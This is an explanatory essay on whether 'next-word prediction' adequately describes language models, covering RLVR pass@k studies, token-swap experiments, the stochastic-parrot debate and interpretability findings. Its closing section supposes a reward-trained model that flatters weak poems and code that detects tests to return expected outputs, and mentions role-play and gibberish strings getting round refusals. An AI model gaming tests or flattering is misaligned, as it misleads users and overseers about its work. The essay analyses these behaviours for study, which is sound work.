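*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable ones. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1-preview also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

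On the original tests, o1 was nearly as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones. The gap returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i" into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. o1 was almost perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Accuracy alone can therefore miss a difficulty that the model overcomes with extra reasoning.

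OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tests on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the nearest recent evidence, found that models solved well-known probability problems almost perfectly but did significantly worse when a different story disguised the same problem. Reasoning generally made models more robust on counterintuitive problems. But this test varies how familiar the question is, while the cipher test varies how probable the answer is, so it can't show that the earlier effect persists.

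### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) clearly raises scores in mathematics and programming. The dispute is over whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve already. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

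$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose that a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The average over the two problems depends heavily on $k$:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On one set of competition problems,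 the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could.

With enough attempts, a model may get a right answer through bad reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

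Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what an RLVR model can solve. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation uses the next-token loss, so by this measure training on prediction added more than RLVR, which replaces that objective.

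Other work also finds that the ability is already present in the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing its most probable token, solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) changed only how it sampled from a base model, making high-probability whole answers even more likely. This matched or beat a leading reinforcement learning method on single attempts, but required extra computation for each answer.

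*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled what models had learned before reinforcement learning. Some were trained only on solutions that work forwards from the given facts, some only on solutions that work backwards from the goal, and some on both. During reinforcement learning, the models trained on both methods learned to choose the suitable one. Those trained on one method did not discover the other, but they learned to use their method on longer problems, which is more than a change of style.

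### Problems the base model never solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@k can hide new abilities. In a typical training run, the model tries each problem eight times. If one of those attempts succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it can still concentrate the model's probability on a few solutions and make the model lose the ability to solve other problems.

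In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, extending training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised first-attempt accuracy on two test sets only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that had been solvable were no longer solved.

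A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Some apparently new abilities could therefore be luck. Better evidence of new abilities comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. Training had no successes to reinforce on those problems, so it must have worked by discouraging failed approaches.

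*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It finds that learning hard problems can enable a model to solve new problems but makes it forget easier ones. On heavily trained subjects the forgetting hides this gain, but pass@k can rise on unfamiliar tasks, where the model forgets little. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that most of the benefit of its improved training method came from keeping problems that the base model solved only occasionally. This second study covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

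Longer training may also matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement was in the format of answers, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when format was marked leniently. *Scaling Up RL* reports a 54.8% improvement on logic puzzles after prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These higher average scores can't settle the dispute, because a model that uses an old ability more reliably will also score higher.

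The disagreement is partly about what counts as having an ability. Given enough attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would form a correct proof, so saying that the base model can solve a problem means little without a limit on attempts. Raising the chance of success from 2% to 90% greatly helps someone who asks once and can't check the answer, but it barely changes pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct.

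### How much can a few tokens change?

Reinforcement learning changes even fewer token choices than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5 32B with two RLVR versions on text the trained models had written. The next-token probabilities were nearly the same at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and at over 83% for DAPO, which has no KL penalty. An SFT version differed from the base model at many more positions.

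The researchers then swapped tokens between the models. They let the base model write a solution, but wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount, they drew the next token from the trained model. They also did the reverse. These are the results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 8% right | 8% right |
| Trained model alone | 26% right | 45% right |
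| Base model with some tokens from the trained model | over 25% right (3.9% of tokens swapped) | over 44% right (7.8% swapped) |
| Trained model with some tokens from the base model | under 9% right (5% swapped) | under 9% right (10.1% swapped) |

So a small share of the tokens accounts for the whole improvement. Accuracy rose or fell steadily with the number of swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Most of the base model's substitutes were words that a human reader might have accepted as sensible, but they still made the solution go wrong.

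*Sparse but Critical* interprets RLVR as steering the base model towards solutions it could already reach. Where the base and trained models clearly differed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar view by examining the network's internals, and finds that training improves results by changing the output probabilities rather than the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

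However, an answer within the base model's reach may still be unlikely. The SimpleRL experiment swapped about 38 tokens per answer. If the base model had an 80% chance of choosing each of them by itself, it would choose all 38 about once in 5,000 answers. At 50% each, it would do so about once in 275 billion. These figures exaggerate the difficulty because other routes also lead to a right answer, but they show how small changes add up. The experiment also used the trained model at every step to find where swaps were needed, and a base model working alone doesn't have that help.

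The mathematics of divergence leads to the same conclusion. The KL divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the trained model's answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}_i\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_i$ compares the two models' probabilities for token $i$, given the answer so far. Suppose two models assign identical probabilities at 999 of the 1,000 positions in an answer. They differ only at the first, where one produces "Yes" 99% of the time and the other produces "No" 99% of the time. The average divergence is only 0.0045 nats per token, but the models nearly always give opposite answers.

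The finding that few tokens changed therefore supports the claim that most of the trained model's knowledge and grammar come from the base model, but not the claim that its behaviour changed little. For example, the single word "sorry" can decide whether the model refuses, even though the base model would write much the same apology after that word.

### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

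In the language-drift experiments described earlier, RLVR made the reasoning of small Llama and Gemma models harder for other models to follow. This seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues' claim that a base model could have written the solutions its trained version produces. They found that the base model's perplexity on those solutions was as low as on its own more typical solutions.

The choice of model may explain the difference. Yue and colleagues made that measurement on a Qwen model, using only two competition problems, and Qwen was also the family whose reasoning stayed readable in the drift experiments. Much of the other evidence that RLVR changes little also comes from Qwen models, including the main token-swapping results and the 29 recovered school problems. Qwen's base models are already capable, so training may have less to add.

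The evidence on other model families is mixed. Yue and colleagues also found the pass@k pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, and the Alibaba team reports similarly sparse changes in a Mistral model. A more demanding test would take a model whose reasoning has clearly drifted from its base model's, and swap a few of its tokens into solutions that the base model otherwise writes. If the base model could no longer finish the solutions, training would have done more than steer it.

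## Is "next-word prediction" an adequate description?

Most of an assistant's knowledge comes from its base model, but further training can change its answers a great deal. Someone could accept both findings and still call the assistant a next-word predictor. Many people who use the phrase also mean something more, for instance that the model doesn't understand what it writes, or that it can't do anything very useful or dangerous. Those claims need separate arguments, and most of the published arguments apply to base models as much as to assistants.

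### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) give the best-known sceptical account in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published before ChatGPT. They define a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. A language pairs forms with meanings, they argue, but the training text contains only forms, so the system never has access to meaning. They describe it as combining forms from that text according to their probabilities, like a parrot with a random element.

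Bender and colleagues also argue that people who read a text automatically build a picture of its writer, including what the writer believes and wants to convey, even when nobody wrote it. One example in the paper is a series of GPT-3 answers about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, which include a detailed career for its leader. Bender and colleagues think the coherence we see in such text comes mostly from us as readers. This part of the argument still holds up, since a model can write an invented birthday as smoothly as a real one.

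They also discuss steering a model towards certain styles or topics, which resembles today's post-training. They deny that steering gives a system an intention to communicate, and suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. RLHF doesn't change the answer, but a company could by accepting responsibility for its assistant's errors.

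Shanahan recommends keeping the training objective in mind when talking about language models. He argues that when somebody asks a bare model who first walked on the Moon, it is really answering the question of which words would probably come next in human text. It does the same when somebody asks where Frodo Baggins went after his quest, even though that answer is a fact about a novel rather than the world. He therefore advises caution about saying that a bare model believes anything. He thinks the word "believes" fits better when the model is part of a larger system that can check its claims against outside sources.

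Knowing that a language model was trained to predict the next word helps people anticipate, without looking inside the network, behaviour that would be strange in a person. For example, a base model may answer a question with more questions, and a model may give three different birthdays for the same man. Even o1-preview, after extensive reinforcement learning, decoded messages less reliably when the right answer was an improbable sentence.

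A language model's output carries information about the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the answers base models gave most consistently were also the most likely to be right. This is evidence against a much stronger version of the claim. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said in a lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, which draws from the same answers whatever the question. "By chance" is defensible only if it means that training never aimed at truth, but RLVR does reward correct answers.

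*Against LLM Reductionism*, a forum post, lists other versions of this claim, in which models only match patterns, rephrase web pages or look up answers in an enormous table. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the parrot slogan survives because it combines several arguments, so refuting one doesn't stop people from using the others. Grzankowski and colleagues separate two of them, the claim that a model predicts words and the claim that it is a parrot. A next-word predictor might in principle be sensitive to meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words, so evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second.

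### Does training on outcomes supply meaning?

In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges argues that the parrot argument faces a dilemma. If it covers only systems trained on string prediction, it leaves out today's leading models, which developers also train on images and with reinforcement learning. If it covers those models too, its premise about the training data is no longer true.

Part of this dilemma depends on post-training. Bender and colleagues relied on a 2020 paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller accepted that a system might learn some of the meaning of Java, a programming language, from code that comes with tests showing what it is supposed to do. As Gyges points out, reinforcement learning now uses test results on a large scale, so by Bender and Koller's standard it gives models some access to meaning. But the concession only concerns what a system could learn, and passing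 tests connects a program to its results, which is very different from connecting the word "carrot" to carrots.

According to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* in The New Atlantis, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that language models work on "fossilized" human language and lack models of the world. The fossil metaphor suits pretraining but is less apt for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from judgments of text it has just written.

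Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, deny that knowledge requires direct contact with the world. They are responding to Bender and Koller's parable, in which an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages without seeing the islands. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus would never know what the words mean. Gomes and Shyam reply that people build most of their knowledge on other knowledge, and that centuries of research and writing have tied texts closely to the world.

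They also describe next-token prediction as a way of learning which strings belong to a language. Suppose a tiny language has only two sentences, "the cat sat" and "the dog slept". To check whether a string belongs to it, we can remove the string's tokens one at a time from the right, keeping at each step whatever could have come before the removed token. For "the cat sat", removing "sat" leaves "the cat", removing "cat" leaves "the", and removing "the" leaves an empty string, so the sentence belongs. For "the cat slept", removing "slept" leaves "the dog", because only that can come before "slept". The second step then fails because "the dog" doesn't end in "cat". Each pretraining example pairs the start of a text with its next token, which corresponds to one step of such a check.

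The errors on improbable answers show that how a model learns language can affect how it later uses it, so Gomes and Shyam go too far when they conclude that next-token prediction is a method of acquiring language and implies nothing about its use. But they also note that a model's prediction loss is a poor guide to its scores on reasoning tests, which is a good reason not to infer a model's abilities from its training objective.

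### Has further training made the phrase out of date?

The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that "next-word prediction" describes only the first stage of training. In her 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, she replies to an essay in *The Atlantic* in which Tyler Austin Harper described models as making statistical guesses about the next word. She calls this "highbrow misinformation", meaning claims that are rarely strictly false but mislead readers.

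Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to show what a pure predictor does. When she asked who was president in 1880, the model continued the sentence with an invented political career. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as part of the text and continued with a description of a Mrs Taylor and her letters. Claude responded to the same instruction with verse about Rutherford B. Hayes, in uneven metre.

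This comparison shows that assistants behave differently from GPT-2, but GPT-2 is also much smaller and older. The URIAL experiment is fairer because it used larger, newer base models. With only a suitable prompt, they did about as well as their post-trained versions. Instruction tuning, which Piper credits with the change, is also usually next-token training on written answers. She underrates the base model when she writes that almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see comes from later training. In the RLVR studies, base models could already solve many of the mathematics problems if they had enough attempts.

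Piper also points out that a chatbot can write grammatical but very surprising text on request, which she argues it couldn't do if it could only produce the likeliest next token. She concludes that prediction is an ability the model can use, even to choose unlikely words, and not what the model is. But a defender of the phrase can reply that surprising text is likely after a request for surprising text. For example, "zebra" is an improbable word after "The judge adjourned the", but much less so if the earlier text asks for an absurd ending.

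Her other argument is about what models can do. While she was writing, Claude found and installed GPT-2 in five minutes. In another window, it was modifying a computer game, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot, read the error message and fixed the problem. She claims that for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict what Claude will do is to imagine a very clever, very motivated person. This claim is testable, but she supports it only with these examples. One reader of The Argument replied that a feature written with one of Claude's models had contained subtle bugs, and that using it had at best saved no time.

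That reader also gave the standard reply that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage. On this view, fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions and hidden prompts shift it further, but almost all the information is in the base model. The claim about information is largely right for factual knowledge, but the shifted probabilities are not necessarily still predictions. Suppose a weather service thinks the chance of rain is 30% but announces 90% because its customers like to be warned. The 90% was produced by adjusting a forecast, but it is not the service's estimate of how likely rain is.

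A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* thinks that models with only pretraining solely predict the likelihood of tokens, but that this description stops being true after post-training. Piper puts the change at the same point. That is slightly too early, because post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which is still text prediction. The description becomes doubtful only when developers start training for reward.

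### The training process and what it builds

Scott Alexander's reply doesn't rely on post-training. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, from February 2026, he argues that the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He compares people and language models at several levels:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
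| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
| How the learner learns | By predicting the next sensation | By predicting the next token |
| What the learning builds | Knowledge of the world and ways of thinking | Probably something similar |
| How the hardware does it | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of activity in the network |

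Alexander argues that training a network to predict tokens doesn't mean its internal steps consist of guesses about which token tends to follow which. Similarly, evolution favoured brains that helped people reproduce, but somebody doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy.

The second row of the table is the most disputable. It relies on predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input, and Alexander calls the match with language models close but not exact. His main point doesn't depend on this row, because the comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery.

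Training still shapes how a model behaves. Next-token training helps explain why models do worse when the correct answer is improbable, much as evolution helps explain why people crave more sugar than is good for them. Alexander accepts that differences between human and artificial thinking may come from what each learned to predict. His argument applies equally to base models, so it gives no reason to think that RLHF changed what kind of thing a language model is.

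Besides the Play-Doh argument, Grzankowski and colleagues make one about explanation. They ask why anyone who wants a hard-nosed description of a language model would stop at "next-token predictor", since the hardware only does arithmetic and we could call the model a number cruncher. We call it a next-token predictor instead because training organised the arithmetic around predicting tokens. By the same reasoning, they argue, we should recognise that further training organised the predictions around answering questions and giving advice.

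They then imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and one to give baking advice. They are right that next-token prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model gives poor instructions for whisking an egg, but a defender of the phrase can easily add that this model learned to predict text about baseball. Like "translator", which doesn't specify the languages, "next-token predictor" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the corpus.

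Their longer comparison is with the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only things natural selection acts on. The biologist David Hull distinguished between replicators, such as genes, which copy themselves, and interactors, such as animals, which live or die in the world. Biologists need both to explain evolution. The philosophers argue that, similarly, predicting tokens is how a model assembles an answer, but we also need to explain how the answer is organised.

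The comparison with natural selection fits RLHF better than pretraining. Selection acts on whole animals, and this changes how common their genes become. Similarly, the reward model in RLHF scores a whole answer, and training on that score changes the probability of each token in it. The pretraining loss scores each token separately. The philosophers write of reinforcement learning "targeted on next token prediction", which confuses the two stages and describes neither accurately. They also cite the network's use of many earlier tokens as evidence of higher-level structure, but base models use many earlier tokens too.

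### Rhymes and line breaks

In Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it finish the couplet. Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" had become active at the end of the first line, before Haiku wrote any of the second. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

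Li and colleagues couldn't distinguish planning from repetition with their probes, but in this case, changing the network's activity changed the line that followed. The network's computation therefore isn't always limited to the next word.

However, next-token training can produce this kind of planning without any reward. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* proves that if a test can tell a model's next $k$ tokens from real text, then the model's next-token loss could be lower. Suppose that 90% of couplets in the corpus rhyme but only 60% of the model's do. Multiplying the probability of every rhyming couplet by $0.9/0.6$ and of every other couplet by $0.1/0.4$ would reduce the average loss per couplet by

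$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

To make this correction one token at a time, the network has to estimate during the second line how likely it is to reach a rhyme. A good predictor of poetry therefore needs to look ahead. The theorem doesn't show how a real network looks ahead or whether training always produces this ability. The rhyme experiment examined only a finished chat model, so it can't show at which stage the ability arose.

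The other finding concerns a more literal case of next-token prediction, predicting line breaks. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and the line break is a token. If the width is 80 characters, the current line has 74, and the next word needs nine, a line break should come next. To predict it, a model has to count the characters so far and compare the total with the line width.

Alexander describes an Anthropic study of how Claude does this. Claude's network places the possible character counts along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, in six-dimensional space. Using a separate feature for each count would take 100 features for a line of 100 characters, and networks can't control a feature's strength finely enough to use a single feature that grows with the count. The network compares the count with the expected length by an operation that amounts to rotating such curves.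 Alexander calls his own explanation of the geometry "half-hearted", so its details deserve some caution.

Line breaks are better evidence than rhymes of where such mechanisms come from. A rater comparing two answers might prefer one that rhymes, but has little reason to reward correct prediction of line breaks in an old document. The counting mechanism therefore very probably comes from pretraining, which suggests that a next-word predictor can be complicated inside even without RLHF.

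### Three descriptions and five cases

A good description should help people forecast what a model will do before they see it. We can treat an assistant as a corpus predictor, which continues text as its training documents would. We can treat it as a simulated character, which does what an honest and helpful Assistant would do, as in Marks and colleagues' persona selection model. Or we can treat it as a reward-trained policy, which writes whatever scored well in training. These lead to different expectations in five cases:

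| Case | Corpus predictor | Simulated character | Reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a source the model doesn't know | An invented citation in the right format | An admission of ignorance | A guess or an admission, depending on the scoring |
| A harmful request | Whatever usually follows such a request in documents | A refusal, unless the prompt changes the character | A refusal if the request resembles ones it learned to refuse |
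| A weak poem from a hopeful user | A mixture of praise and criticism | Kind but honest comments | Praise, if raters liked praise |
| A cipher with an improbable answer | A fluent but wrong sentence | The right answer, or an admission of difficulty | The right answer, if training rewarded similar puzzles |
| A long programming task with tests | A realistic work log, including mistakes | Careful work and an honest report | Whatever passes the tests |

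Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false answer about Karpathy's papers, which fits the corpus description, and declined to guess about Batson's, which fits the character description. The reward description doesn't predict which name will cause the error, but it best predicts how often a model will guess, as Kang and colleagues showed by changing only the score for "I don't know".

The corpus description explains refusals poorly, because in most documents a polite refusal seldom follows a request. Web pages now include conversations with chatbots, though, so recent base models may have learned some refusals from them. The reward description explains why small changes in training can have large effects, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment with unanswerable problems. The character description better explains why role-play can get round a refusal. It doesn't easily explain why near-gibberish strings can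 do the same, since no recognisable character would have a reason to give in to them.

Suppose a reference model praises a weak poem half the time and raters prefer praise to criticism 60% of the time. The reward gap is then about 0.41. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for $p^*$ multiplies the odds of praise by about 58, so the trained model praises the poem about 98% of the time. Only the reward description would lead us to expect a mild preference for praise to become an almost fixed habit of flattery. But without information about the raters, one could explain any behaviour by inventing raters who liked it. People also flatter one another in writing, so the reference model may flatter too, and a fair test would give it the same poems.

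McCoy and colleagues found that language models decode a cipher more accurately when the answer is probable text than when it is improbable. Only the corpus description predicts this gap. A competent character should apply the same rule to both kinds of message, and so should a policy rewarded for right answers. The reward description does predict that scores will rise on both kinds, as they did from GPT-4 to o1-preview.

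Success at a long task, such as Piper's computer game, fits all three descriptions. A corpus predictor could draw on programmers' logs, which include crashes and repairs, a conscientious assistant would fix the crash, and reward training would reinforce the attempts that worked. Success at long tasks does show that a model rarely makes mistakes or can recover from them. To finish a 200-step task half the time, it must make an unrecovered error on no more than about one step in 290. An impossible task would distinguish the descriptions better. If no honest program could pass the tests, a conscientious assistant should report the problem, while a policy trained only on test results might write code that detects the tests and returns the expected output. A corpus predictor might do either, depending on what the log so far resembled.

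These descriptions are compatible, since a network could learn characters by predicting text and then learn from rewards which one to portray. But someone who picks a description after seeing the result can explain any result, so making a forecast requires choosing beforehand. The cases suggest that the corpus is the best guide to factual content and to errors on improbable answers; the reward, to how often a model guesses, refuses or agrees; and the character, to how it will behave in situations that training didn't cover. This division is provisional, because much of the evidence comes from small or older models and the flattery example uses invented numbers.

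### Is the phrase true, and is it informative?

"It predicts the next word" correctly describes the output format of every model discussed here, provided that "predicts" means only "assigns probabilities to". The description is barely informative, because the chain rule lets us describe any source of text this way, including a person typing. The format explains why a model can give different answers to the same question, and why it can correct a wrong word only by writing more. But we can't infer from the format what a model can do or how much harm it could cause. Grzankowski and colleagues worry that people who accept the phrase will see no reason to fear these systems or to blame them for biased output. That would be a mistake even if the phrase were a complete description, because software can run a model's output as commands.

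"Next-word prediction" accurately describes the training objective of base models and of models with only supervised fine-tuning. It is informative about these models if we also know what text they learned from. For an assistant trained with RLHF or RLVR, it describes only part of the training. It still helps to explain what the assistant knows and some of its mistakes, but it is misleading about refusals, confidence and flattery, which depend heavily on what developers rewarded. It would be more accurate, though clumsier, to call the assistant a text predictor that developers then trained for reward.

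The phrase is false as a description of the computation if it means that the network considers only the next word or just looks up which words tend to follow which. The rhyme experiment contradicts the first idea, and the counting mechanism contradicts the second. The phrase is true if it means only that the computation ends in probabilities for the next token, but then it adds nothing to the description of the output. Researchers could credit RLHF with a mechanism such as rhyme planning only if they looked for it in both the base model and the supervised version and found it in neither.
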